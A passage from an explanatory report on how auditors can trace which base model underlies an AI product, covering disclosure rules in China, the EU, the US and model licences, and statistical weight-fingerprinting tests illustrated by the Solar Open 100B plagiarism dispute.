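The authorities receive much more than they publish. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's industry department (广州市工业和信息化局), lists what companies must submit, including an account of how the algorithm works, information on training data, labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. Companies also provide two sets of test accounts, one with their extra moderation filters and one without. Those filing a model must add a safety assessment, which the guide does not require for registration. The regulator publishes an entry and a number at the end of the process.

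According to Sabio, an application to register an app typically includes the underlying model's name, provider and filing number, with proof that the filing exists. A regulator holding all 955 applications could group the apps by model. An outside auditor would have to visit the product pages one at a time and rely on each operator having complied.

Tracing a filed model back to its own base requires another piece of information, which would be simple to collect. Peking University's internal form for AI projects, *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), asks anyone who has fine-tuned a model for the base model's name and official website, whether it is Chinese or foreign, and whether the project uses it under a commercial agreement or a free open-source licence. If the base model has a Chinese filing, the form also asks for the filing company, date and number. The university uses the form only for its own administration,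 but a public version of these fields would let an auditor follow a chain of filed derivatives.

The technical standards encourage some disclosure. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, told companies that build on another company's general-purpose model to use one with a filing. It also said that companies with interactive services "should" disclose information about their use of such a model, but used the stronger "shall" for information about suitable users and uses. A national standard that grew out of this document took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation of the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology*, says in its introduction that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures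 are.

Compliance is also incomplete. 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign. The two lists together had 2,200 entries at the end of October. Sabio notes that the campaign targeted failure to file or register, but it also covered other violations, so not all 14,000 products were missing from the register. The rules generally don't cover products for a company's own staff. The register is therefore a poor basis for counting the whole market, though it is a good source for tracing a particular Chinese app.

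### The EU AI Act passes information down the supply chain

The European Union's AI Act puts its main documentation duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider develops such a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. As a rough guide, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train and can generate language, images or video. The European Commission sets out the duties in a Q&A on its guidelines.

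A provider prepares three main documents. The fullest covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and the provider gives it to the EU's AI Office on request. National authorities can ask the AI Office to obtain information for them. Companies that build the model into their own products get a separate document without having to ask. This one explains what the model is for, how to integrate it, and what kind of data went into it. The public gets only a summary of the training content.

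If Acorn is on sale in Europe, the company behind it should therefore have received documentation for Nova. Acorn's customers have no matching right to see it. The Act requires many AI systems to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, but not to name the model. An auditor who works for a large customer can ask for the documentation before the customer signs a contract. A researcher with no commercial relationship to Acorn would probably have to rely on other evidence.

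Even Acorn's developer may receive no documents if Nova is open-source. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the documents for authorities and other companies if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information and do not charge for the model. They still have to publish the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category.

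These duties began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office offered to work with providers that had joined the EU's voluntary code of practice instead of penalising them for gaps. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary for an older model may be legal.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

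Most companies that adapt a model do not take on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes a provider when its modification significantly changes what the model can do or how risky it is. The main indicator is whether the modification took more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. If C is the compute behind the original model and M is the compute behind the modification, the condition is

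M > C/3.

This is the same as saying that the modification accounts for more than a quarter of the combined total, C + M.

Composer 2, Cursor's model built on Kimi K2.5, is far over the line if Cursor's figures are right. According to Cursor's Lee Robinson, about a quarter of the compute went into the base. If this is a share of all training compute, the other three quarters came from Cursor:

M = 3C, and 3C ÷ (C/3) = 9.

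Cursor's added training therefore used three times as much compute as the original training, which is nine times the threshold. According to some reports, the quarter is only a share of pretraining. If so, Cursor would still be over the threshold unless Moonshot had spent more than eight times as much compute on later training of Kimi K2.5 as on its pretraining. Even then, Cursor's own reinforcement learning could put it over the threshold.

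Some other products exceed the threshold and others don't. The fine-tuning estimates below assume that compute is proportional to the number of tokens, which is reasonable when the model stays the same size. Llama 2 was trained on about two trillion tokens, so the threshold for modifying it would be about 667 billion tokens.

| Product | Added compute as a share of the original | Above one third? |
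|---|---|---|
| A wrapper | 0% | No |
| Llama 2 fine-tuned on one billion tokens | About 0.05% | No |
| Llama 2 trained further on 700 billion tokens | About 35% | Yes, narrowly |
| Composer 2 | About 300% | Yes |
| Composer 2.5, if Cursor's share was 85% | About 567% | Yes |

Wrappers and ordinary fine-tuned models fall far below the threshold, and these are the products whose base model an auditor is most likely to need to find. A company above the threshold takes on a provider's duties only for what it changed. It must document its modifications and new training data, but does not have to write new documentation for the base model.

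The public summary could still reveal the base model in such a case. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that both the Commission's template for the summary and the documentation form in the code of practice call for information on modified models. The template has an entry for the earlier models that a modified one depends on. For a product like Composer 2, the summary is therefore the EU document to look for first. But the guidelines are not binding and the Commission judges each case separately, so the calculation does not prove that Cursor has to publish a summary.

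Orrick's main objection is that a company can fine-tune a model on new data, and give it different biases and risks, without crossing the threshold that would make the company a provider. The original provider would then seem to remain responsible for the documentation, but the Act doesn't require the company to tell it what has changed, so nobody may end up updating the documents. Orrick recommends that providers write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. This is difficult for open-source models, because their providers could lose their exemption if they restrict how people use and modify them.

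The guidelines also do not specify whether a company must add up a series of small modifications, so Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. Orrick reads the guidelines as making an exception for companies that sell a modified model under their own name, which could be responsible for it even below the threshold. If the Commission adopted this reading, many rebranded models would fall under the rules. In its own answers, the Commission does not mention the exception, and it describes the one-third rule as a way to spare "the vast majority of developers" from heavy paperwork. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a renamed fine-tune has any EU documentation of its own.

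### American procurement and state law

The United States has no general rule requiring companies to disclose the base model behind a product, but federal agencies can ask for the information when they buy software. In memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies buying large language models to obtain an acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users and a way to report problems. The card may well name the base model, but the vendor gives the card to the agency. An outside auditor could request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the vendor could object that it contains confidential business information.

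A ban on one supplier can also give companies a reason to trace which models they use. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a supply-chain risk in 2026, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The procurement statute behind the designation, 41 U.S.C. 4713, lets an agency exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts but does not require contractors to report the models inside their software. The designation therefore does not appear to create a general duty for contractors to search every product for Claude.

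A contractor would have to trace Claude only if its contract or a formal exclusion order under a related law required it. The standard federal clause for those orders requires a contractor to make a "reasonable inquiry" and promptly report any banned item it finds. The clause also covers subcontractors, but it does not require an audit. A contractor could therefore ask its software suppliers, receive no mention of Claude and meet the standard while still using a wrapper around it. Defence contractors have a commercial reason to look harder, but they would normally share their findings only with the Pentagon.

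Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a summary of the data used to train generative AI systems that they offer to Californians. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify a system, for example by fine-tuning it. It does not require companies to name the base model, but a summary that covers only a small, specialised dataset is a hint that the company started from someone else's model.

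Another California law, SB 942, covers images, video and audio, but not text, from AI services with more than a million monthly users. Since August 2026, their providers have had to embed hidden data in each file, including the provider's name and the name and version of the AI system. The system name can be a product brand.

### Supplier lists and licences

Privacy and customer contracts sometimes reveal information about models that AI laws don't require companies to disclose. A company that sends users' data to another company usually has to list the recipient as a subcontractor. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, publishes a list of the suppliers behind its AI service in China, and all four entries are Alibaba Cloud models. Two have recognisable names, Qwen-Max and Qwen-Max-Longcontext. The names of the other two, Tongyi-jetbrains-chat-plus-v1 and Tongyi-jetbrains-completion-v1,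 identify the supplier but not the exact base model.

Many companies list only the supplier, not the model. If Acorn listed a cloud company that hosts dozens of models, an auditor could narrow the search but not identify the model. Cedar might have no entry at all, because it runs its copy of Nova on its own servers and sends no data to Nova's developer.

Open-weight licences can require a product to name the model it uses. Under the community licence for Llama 3.1 and later 3-series models, anyone who distributes Llama or a product containing it must prominently display "Built with Llama" on a website, interface, about page or similar place. A company that uses Llama or its outputs to create or improve another model, and then distributes that model, must also put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. A name beginning with "Llama" can therefore mean that a model's weights are derived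 from Llama's or only that it was trained on Llama's outputs, and an auditor would need the weights to tell which.

The display rule is broad, but it is up to Meta to enforce it. A missing label is weak evidence that a product does not use Llama, since the product's maker may have overlooked the rule or may use Llama through a hosting company under different terms.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires a company to prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its product's user interface only if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The requirement also covers derivatives, so it still applies to heavily fine-tuned versions of the model.

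Private agreements can replace these terms. Composer 2's launch post does not name Kimi, but that alone does not show that Cursor broke the public licence, because Moonshot has not published its agreement covering Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5. A developer can also change the terms from one release to the next, so an auditor should check the licence for each version.

### AI bills of materials

Software companies already exchange software bills of materials, which list the components in their products. When someone discovers a flaw in one component, a customer can search the lists for every affected product. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP.

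Both can record lineage. SPDX has a relationship called "descendantOf" to link a model to its parent, and CycloneDX has a "pedigree" section for a component's ancestors. A minimal CycloneDX entry for Cedar's model could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "Cedar-model",
  "version": "1.0",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
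        "name": "Nova",
        "version": "2.1"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

An entry can also include a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. If two products list the same hash for their model files, they almost certainly contain identical weights. An auditor can learn very little about ancestry from different hashes, because changing a single weight changes the hash completely. For Cedar, the auditor would have to rely on the "ancestors" field, which its developer could leave empty or fill in wrongly. Acorn has no model file to list, but CycloneDX allows it to record Nova as an external service.

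These formats would be more useful to an auditor than any of the disclosures above, because software can read thousands of entries and group them by base model. But SPDX and CycloneDX don't require anyone to record the information. A customer has to ask for a bill of materials in its contract, specify that it must include the base model, and require a new one whenever the model changes. Even then, the supplier can insist that the customer keep it confidential.

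### What each regime leaves hidden

| Regime | Who discloses, and to whom | What an outside auditor can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese registration | App operators, to the regulator and users | The displayed model name and number; the public list | The base of a filed derivative; apps whose operators ignore the rules |
| Chinese filing | Companies running a model, to the regulator and users | The service, company and filing number | Whether the model is a base model, a derivative or a copy |
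| EU duties for model providers | Providers, to the AI Office, companies using the model and the public | The training summary, which should name the base of a heavily modified model | Technical documents; which products use the model |
| EU treatment of wrappers and light fine-tunes | No duty on the modifier to document the model | Nothing specific to the product | The base model and any changes to it |
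| US federal purchasing | Vendors, to the agency | Whatever the agency releases | Most model cards and contractors' findings |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers, to the public | A summary of training data | The base model, unless the developer volunteers it |
| California's SB 942 | Large providers, through data in generated media | The name and version of the AI system | The model behind a brand name; all text products |
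| Supplier lists | Companies sharing users' data, to customers and often the public | The supplier and sometimes the model | Models that a company runs itself |
| Llama 3.1 licence | Companies distributing Llama or products containing it, to the public | "Built with Llama" and the model's name | Products that omit the label; whether a "Llama" model has Llama's weights |
| Kimi K2.5 licence | Large commercial products, to users | "Kimi K2.5" in the interface | Smaller products and those with private agreements |
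| AI bills of materials | Suppliers, to customers whose contracts require them | Usually nothing, unless the supplier publishes the file | Ancestors that the supplier leaves out; changes since the last version |

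## Testing for common ancestry when the weights are available

An auditor who has the weights of two models can test whether they share a random initialisation, regardless of what their developers have disclosed. A similarity score alone is not enough to establish this. In January 2026 the head of one South Korean AI company publicly accused another company of copying a Chinese model based on such a score, and apologised two days later.

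### The false alarm over Solar Open 100B

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a contest to develop national AI models, and gives the competing teams computing power. In effect, each team had to submit a base model. According to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, the ministry asked for models whose developers had done everything from design to pretraining, and ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign models. KoreaTechDesk reports that the ministry judged this by technical evidence such as random initialisation and a complete training record.

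The startup Upstage presented its entry, Solar Open 100B, on 30 December 2025. On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived it from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko had compared the two models' normalisation weights and found a similarity of 96.8% in some places, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

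A language model repeatedly rescales the numbers passing through it to keep them in a workable range, then multiplies each one by a learned normalisation weight. In Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air, these weights come in sets of 4,096. They typically start at 1 and stay mostly positive during training, which is enough to produce a high cosine similarity between the normalisation weights of unrelated models.

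Suppose a and b are two long lists of independent random numbers, both with mean m and standard deviation s. Their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²).

Because the lists are independent, the products aᵢbᵢ average m². The squares average m² + s². For long lists, the cosine similarity is therefore close to

m² / (m² + s²) = 1 / (1 + (s/m)²).

| Spread as a share of the mean (s/m) | Expected cosine similarity of unrelated lists |
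|---|---|
| 10% | 0.990 |
| 18.2% | 0.968 |
| 23% | 0.950 |
| 50% | 0.800 |
| 100% | 0.500 |

A spread of about 18% of the mean is thus enough to give Ko's 96.8% by chance.

Subtracting each list's mean before computing their cosine similarity fixes this, and the result is the Pearson correlation. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, but their Pearson correlation is −1 because one rises exactly as the other falls.

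Ko's company, Sionic AI, later redid the comparison this way. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* also includes INTELLECT-3, a known derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated model from Microsoft.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Derivative and parent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
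| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Phi had a higher cosine similarity to both models than they had to each other. If Ko had checked a single unrelated model first, the accusation would have looked baseless. Sionic AI gives the original figure as 0.99 instead of 96.8%, but neither number is unusual for unrelated models.

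Comparing the layers showed no sign of copying either. In a derivative, layer 10 should resemble its parent's layer 10 much more than its parent's layer 30. Between Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air, the average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers with the same number and 0.940 for layers with different numbers.

Sionic AI also found that INTELLECT-3's normalisation weights matched its parent's even though the developer hadn't frozen them during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed up to 96% of these weights in the earliest layers, but only by tiny amounts. Sionic AI still cautions that normalisation weights alone can't settle a model's ancestry.

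### Upstage's evidence and the ministry's decision

Upstage answered on 2 January with a public session in Seoul, according to Digital Today. Chief executive Kim Sung-hoon showed training logs and checkpoints. The model's error started high and fell over about three months of training, while its scores on a standard knowledge test rose. A fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air would normally have started with a low error, because it would have inherited what GLM had already learned.

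These records were Upstage's best evidence because they covered the whole model. But they came from the company under suspicion, so an auditor would want copies of the earliest checkpoints. If the records are genuine, the final model should share ancestry with those checkpoints, and none of them should share ancestry with GLM.

Kim also compared the tokenizers. Solar Open's has 196,000 entries and the other model's has about 150,000. They share about 80,000, which is 41% of Solar Open's vocabulary, whereas Kim said that tokenizers from the same family generally overlap by more than 70%. But the shared entries are 53% of the smaller vocabulary, so the result depends on which vocabulary the auditor divides by. A company could also replace the tokenizer and keep most of the other weights.

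The normalisation weights make up about 0.0004% of Solar Open. Ko's score covered only those weights, so it was not evidence of whether the other 99.9996% resembled other models. Kim was wrong to say that the small share showed the rest was completely different. KoreaTechDesk misreported the 0.0004% as the share of Solar Open's parameters that matched GLM's.

Ko deleted the original report and argued that Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Kim replied that developers don't publish their training code, so there was nothing to reuse. Upstage had used some open-source code for running the model, and it corrected the licence notice. Shared code doesn't show that two models share weights, though it may raise licensing questions.

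On 3 January Ko apologised for going public before checking the analysis further. Upstage passed the contest's first evaluation on 15 January (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026) and the second in August with a newer model, Solar Open2 (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, 2026).

The ministry did eliminate another team, Naver Cloud, over its model's ancestry. Naver's model had scored well, but its vision encoder, the part that turns images into numbers, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. According to the Asia Business Daily, the government said that teams could use open-source software but had to reinitialise the weights and retrain them on their own data. Digital Today reports that Naver compared the encoder to an optic nerve and said it had built the core of the model itself.

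Some academics objected to the criterion. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argued that a country needs the right and the ability to modify and run a model independently, and that this doesn't require training it from scratch. The case shows that one model can contain weights from two random initialisations. An auditor needs to test the parts of such a model separately.

### A null distribution from reordered units

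An auditor can compare a suspected match with unrelated models, as Sionic AI eventually did with Phi, but may struggle to find enough comparable ones. Zhu and colleagues devised a test that doesn't need unrelated models, because it produces the null distribution by reordering one of the two models being compared.

Each layer of a typical language model contains a block with thousands of hidden units. In Llama-type models, the block has three matrices, G, U and D. If x is the list of numbers entering the block, its output is

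D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)),

where σ is a fixed function applied to every number and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit has one row in G, the matching row in U and the matching column in D. If someone swaps units 5 and 900 in all three matrices, the block adds up the same terms in a different order, so its output stays the same.

Any order of the units is equally likely to emerge, because the developer fills every unit with random numbers in the same way before training, and standard training methods treat all positions alike.

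The invented product Cedar runs a fine-tuned copy of the base model Nova. Nova's unit 5 is still in position 5 in Cedar's model, with slightly different weights. If the auditor shuffles Nova's units, most of the similarity between the two models' weights disappears. Pico has its own random initialisation, so its unit 5 has no special relationship with Nova's, and shuffling Nova's units typically leaves Nova as similar to Pico as before.

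The auditor shuffles one model many times, measures each shuffled copy's similarity to the other model, and counts how many copies (k) score at least as high as the original. The p-value is again (k + 1)/(n + 1), with n shuffled copies in place of n unrelated pairs. This method would also have exposed the problem with Ko's score, because shuffling a list of normalisation weights leaves its mean and spread unchanged, so the shuffled copies would have scored about as high as the original.

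Zhu and colleagues first applied the method to the distance between all the weights of two models, using 99 shuffles. All four derivatives of Llama 2 in their main table had the lowest possible p-value, 0.01, while the four unrelated models had p-values from 0.26 to 0.98. Earlier researchers had dismissed weight distance as unreliable because some related models are further apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that comparing each distance with the distances for shuffled copies puts the results on a common scale.

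### Matching units and combining layers

Getting a p-value of one in a million this way would take about a million shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues developed a faster test that works out how the shuffled copies would behave without generating them.

The auditor takes the matrix U from the same layer of both models and calculates the cosine similarity between every row in one and every row in the other. An algorithm then pairs each unit in the first model with a unit in the second, using no unit twice, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If the models are related, unit 1 should usually pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. The pairing should be random if they are independent.

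Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order. With h units, and dᵢ as the difference between unit i's position and its partner's position, it is

r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)).

If five units are paired in the order 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, only the last two have moved, each by one place. The sum of the squared differences is 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A random order such as 3, 5, 1, 2, 4 gives a sum of 22 and r = −0.1.

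Of the 120 possible orders of five units, five give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so the p-value for the first example is 5/120, or 0.042. Real models give much stronger evidence because they have many more units. A block in a seven-billion-parameter Llama model has 11,008, and random pairings of that many units usually have correlations within about 0.01 of zero. If only 5% of the units kept their partners and the rest paired at random, the correlation would be around 0.05, about five standard deviations from zero. Random pairing of all the units would produce a correlation that high less than once in a million tries.

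The auditor repeats the test for every layer. Because anyone can shuffle the units in one layer without affecting another, the layers give independent p-values if the models are unrelated. Fisher's method combines the p-values from L layers into

X = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L),

which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom when the models are independent. Suppose each of a model's 32 layers has a p-value of 0.1. No single layer is convincing, but X comes to 147, whereas its average for unrelated models is 64. The combined p-value is far below one in a million.

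Another version compares the units' activations instead of rows of weights. Activations are the numbers the units produce when the models process the same input. Zhu and colleagues used random token sequences as the input, so this version doesn't require carefully chosen prompts.

### Results on Llama and OLMo models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models that had the Llama-7B architecture and a publicly documented ancestry. The models descended from six base models and formed 210 pairs, of which 69 were related. The fast tests identified all 69, with p-values below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

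Because these values are so small, an auditor can also use a much stricter cut-off to avoid false matches in large audits. At a cut-off of 0.01, an auditor would expect one or two false matches among the 141 unrelated pairs. Lowering it to one in ten billion would reduce the expected number to practically zero and still find all 69 related pairs.

Llemma, one of the related models, descends from Llama 2 through CodeLlama. Its p-value was as small as the others', even after training on 750 billion further tokens. Comparing the models' predictions was much less reliable. The original Llama's next-token predictions were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were, even though only CodeLlama descends from Llama 2.

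The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, shares ancestry with Llama 2-70B. They found no sign that Llama 2-70B and Llama 3.1-70B share a random initialisation (p = 0.571), although both are from Meta and have similar names. An auditor who counted base models by brand would have put Miqu under Mistral and counted the two Llamas as one.

Unrelated models should be hardest to tell apart when a developer trains them in almost the same way. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained two models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random initialisation and the order of the data. They compared the pair at four points in training, from 100 million to 18 billion tokens, using four versions of the test. The sixteen p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93. Only one was below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce in sixteen tests, so the models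 correctly came out as independent. Commercial models train on far more data, but the rate of false matches for the exact versions of the test doesn't depend on the amount or type of training data.

The p-values are exact only if the developer's training method treats all positions alike. Using different learning rates for different positions would break this assumption. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, could also break it, but Zhu and colleagues extend their proof to cover dropout and note that developers now seldom use it for language models. Only one of the two models has to meet the assumption, so Nova's developer can test a competitor's model without knowing how the competitor trained it.

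### Altered architectures and deliberate disguise

Anyone can defeat the fast test by shuffling a derivative's hidden units after fine-tuning. The product works as before, but its units no longer line up with its parent's. The test then gives a large p-value, so a company can use shuffling to hide a relationship but not to make an unrelated model look related. The test also requires both models to have the same architecture, and pruning can change a derivative's architecture.

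For these cases, Zhu and colleagues match the units twice, once by their activations from G and once by those from U. A company that shuffles the units has to move the rows of both matrices in the same way, or the model stops working. If the models are related, both matchings therefore recover the same shuffled order, so the auditor compares the matchings with each other instead of with the original positions. Matchings between independent models should be unrelated.

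This version of the test no longer gives exact p-values, because no one has proved that the two matchings are independent whenever the models are. G and U train together, which could link the matchings. Zhu and colleagues checked the scores for the 141 unrelated pairs and found them spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, but 141 pairs are too few to check this below about 0.01. A score of 10⁻⁵⁰ is therefore strong evidence of common ancestry, but the auditor shouldn't report it as the exact probability of a coincidence.

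The researchers also tried to defeat the test. They took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, replaced one of its blocks with a randomly initialised block twice as wide, and trained the new block to imitate the old one. They repeated this separately for each of the 32 blocks. The test still matched the retrained blocks to Llama 2's, with scores too small for the computer to represent. Someone who replaced every block at once might do better, but would need more computing power and would risk damaging the model.

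Some models, including GPT-2, have no matrix G. For each of these, the researchers trained a Llama-style block to imitate one of the model's original blocks, then compared the imitations. The comparison gave a score of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, and scores between 0.36 and 0.77 for three unrelated pairs.

The same approach can show which parts two models share. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the larger model's 32 blocks with each of the smaller model's 28 and could tell which blocks Meta had kept. With their p-value cut-off of 0.0001, these 896 comparisons would produce only 0.09 false matches on average if the models were unrelated. Within the first block, Meta had kept 8,192 of the 14,336 hidden units, apparently spread evenly across the block.

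The researchers also ran one of the fast tests on individual matrices of another model, StripedHyena-Nous-7B. The embedding layer and some attention matrices matched Mistral-7B's, but other parts did not. An auditor could use the same approach on a case like Naver's, comparing the vision encoder with Qwen's and testing the language model separately.

Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air would take more work. Solar Open has 48 layers and GLM-4.5-Air has 46, and both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small blocks called experts. A company could reorder the experts as well as the units inside them, so the auditor would have to compare each expert with many others and lower the cut-off to allow for the extra comparisons.

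### Weight products, activations and refusals

Other researchers have looked for fingerprints that remain the same when a company rearranges a model's weights. *HuRef*, by Zeng and colleagues (2024), uses products of matrices. A language model's attention mechanism, which determines how strongly one token affects another, depends on two matrices, Q and K, through the product QKᵀ. A company could disguise them by multiplying Q by some invertible matrix R and adjusting K to compensate, but the product would stay the same:

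(QR)(KR⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = QRR⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ.

A company can rewrite a model's weights without changing its output. In the simplest case, it doubles every number in the query matrix Q and halves every number in the key matrix K, which leaves the product of the two unchanged. HuRef therefore compares two models by calculating the cosine similarity between such products. Zhu and colleagues found other ways of rewriting a model that hide its ancestry from HuRef but not from their own robust test. HuRef also gives a similarity score rather than a p-value.

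*REEF*, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), compares activations, so the auditor has to run both models. Each model processes the same n texts, and the auditor records its activations at a chosen layer. After subtracting the averages, the auditor calculates how similar the activations are for every pair of texts, which gives an n-by-n table for each model. If K and L are now the two tables, the score is their cosine similarity, known as centred kernel alignment:

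CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The size of the tables depends only on the number of texts, so the models can have layers of different widths. Shuffling a model's units doesn't change the score. But two unrelated models may both have learned that recipes are more like each other than like contracts. Their tables will then be somewhat similar, although the models share no weights.

A third approach uses the way models refuse harmful requests. The auditor gives a model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages its activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The auditor then uses cosine similarity to compare this difference, called the refusal direction, with those of candidate base models. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on 76 derivatives of six model families and assigned every one to the right family.

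With no errors in 76 attempts, the true error rate could be as high as about 4%. The task was also easier than many real audits because the right family was always among the candidates. If a model might derive from a family outside the six candidates, the auditor needs a minimum score for declaring a match. The method is much less reliable on models whose developers have deliberately removed refusals, such as the "uncensored" models behind many criminal services.

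| Method | What the auditor compares | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast independence test | The order of matching hidden units | Exact p-value | Shuffled units or a changed architecture |
| Robust independence test | Two matchings of the same units | A score that behaves like a p-value | No proof that the score is exact |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | Similarity score | Some ways of rewriting the weights |
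| REEF | Activations on the same texts | Similarity score | Unrelated models that learned similar patterns |
| Refusal direction | Activations on harmful and harmless prompts | Similarity score | Models with their refusals removed |

The accuracy figures for these methods come from different sets of models, so an auditor can't rank the methods by comparing published results. LeafBench is a benchmark for comparing fingerprinting methods. When both models have the same architecture and nobody is likely to have disguised them, the fast independence test is the natural choice because it gives an exact p-value. If the result is negative, the robust version is a sensible second test.

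### Reconstructing a family tree

None of these methods shows which of two related models came first. This hardly matters for a count of base models, since both belong to the same group. But an auditor who wants to know which products inherited a flaw from a particular derivative needs the whole family tree of models.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz et al., 2025) describes MoTHer, a method for reconstructing a family tree of models from their weights. It measures the distances between models' weights, because fine-tuning usually leaves a model closer to its parent than to more distant relatives. To determine which of two neighbours is the parent, it uses kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are among the weights, which tends to change in a consistent direction during training. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits the distances and parent-child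 directions.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, November 2026) presents TRACE-Edge, a method that doesn't use weights and needs only the probabilities that each model assigns to the tokens of a given text. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to correct answers for that task, and its descendants tend to inherit the increase.

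For each task, the auditor calculates the average log-probability per token that each model gives to a set of correct answers. The change from a possible parent f to a model m is δ. If f is the true parent, δ should be large for the one task that the developer used to turn f into m, and close to zero for the others. The score is

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|),

where δ₁ is the largest change, δ₂ is the second largest and δ_min is the lowest.

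Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics to get model A, then fine-tunes A on translation to get model B. The mathematics training raises the log-probability for mathematics by 0.4, and the translation training raises it for translation by 0.5.

| Possible parent and child | Change in mathematics | Change in translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B (correct) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
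| Base model → B (skips a generation) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B → A (wrong direction) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The algorithm then chooses the tree with the highest total score. Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 trees they built from Llama and Qwen models. Each tree had seven or nine models, including the base. They also tried TRACE-Set, a variant that estimates which tasks each model has learned and looks for a parent with one task fewer.

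| Method | Correct parents, using the actual training examples | Correct parents, using similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Treating every model as a child of the base model | 32% | 32% |
| Similarity of predictions | 62% | 51% |
| TRACE-Set | 84% | 50% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74% | 56% |

An outside auditor seldom has the actual training examples, so the right-hand column is more realistic. The results behind the average also vary widely. With similar examples and trees built from Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE-Edge found only 23% of the parents, fewer than the 33% found by treating every model as a child of the base model. In the tests, the auditor also knew the base model and all the fine-tuning tasks, and no model was missing from the tree. The method doesn't cover merged models, which have more than one parent.

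An auditor with the weights can do much better. Ogawa and colleagues report that a simple tree built from weight distances recovered every link in all 25 trees, but not the direction of the links. If the base model is known, the directions follow, since every link must lead away from it. The trees were small and complete, and their creators had not tried to hide anything, so the result may not carry over to the models on Hugging Face. TRACE-Edge is more useful when a service returns probabilities but not weights.

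### Distillation is outside these tests

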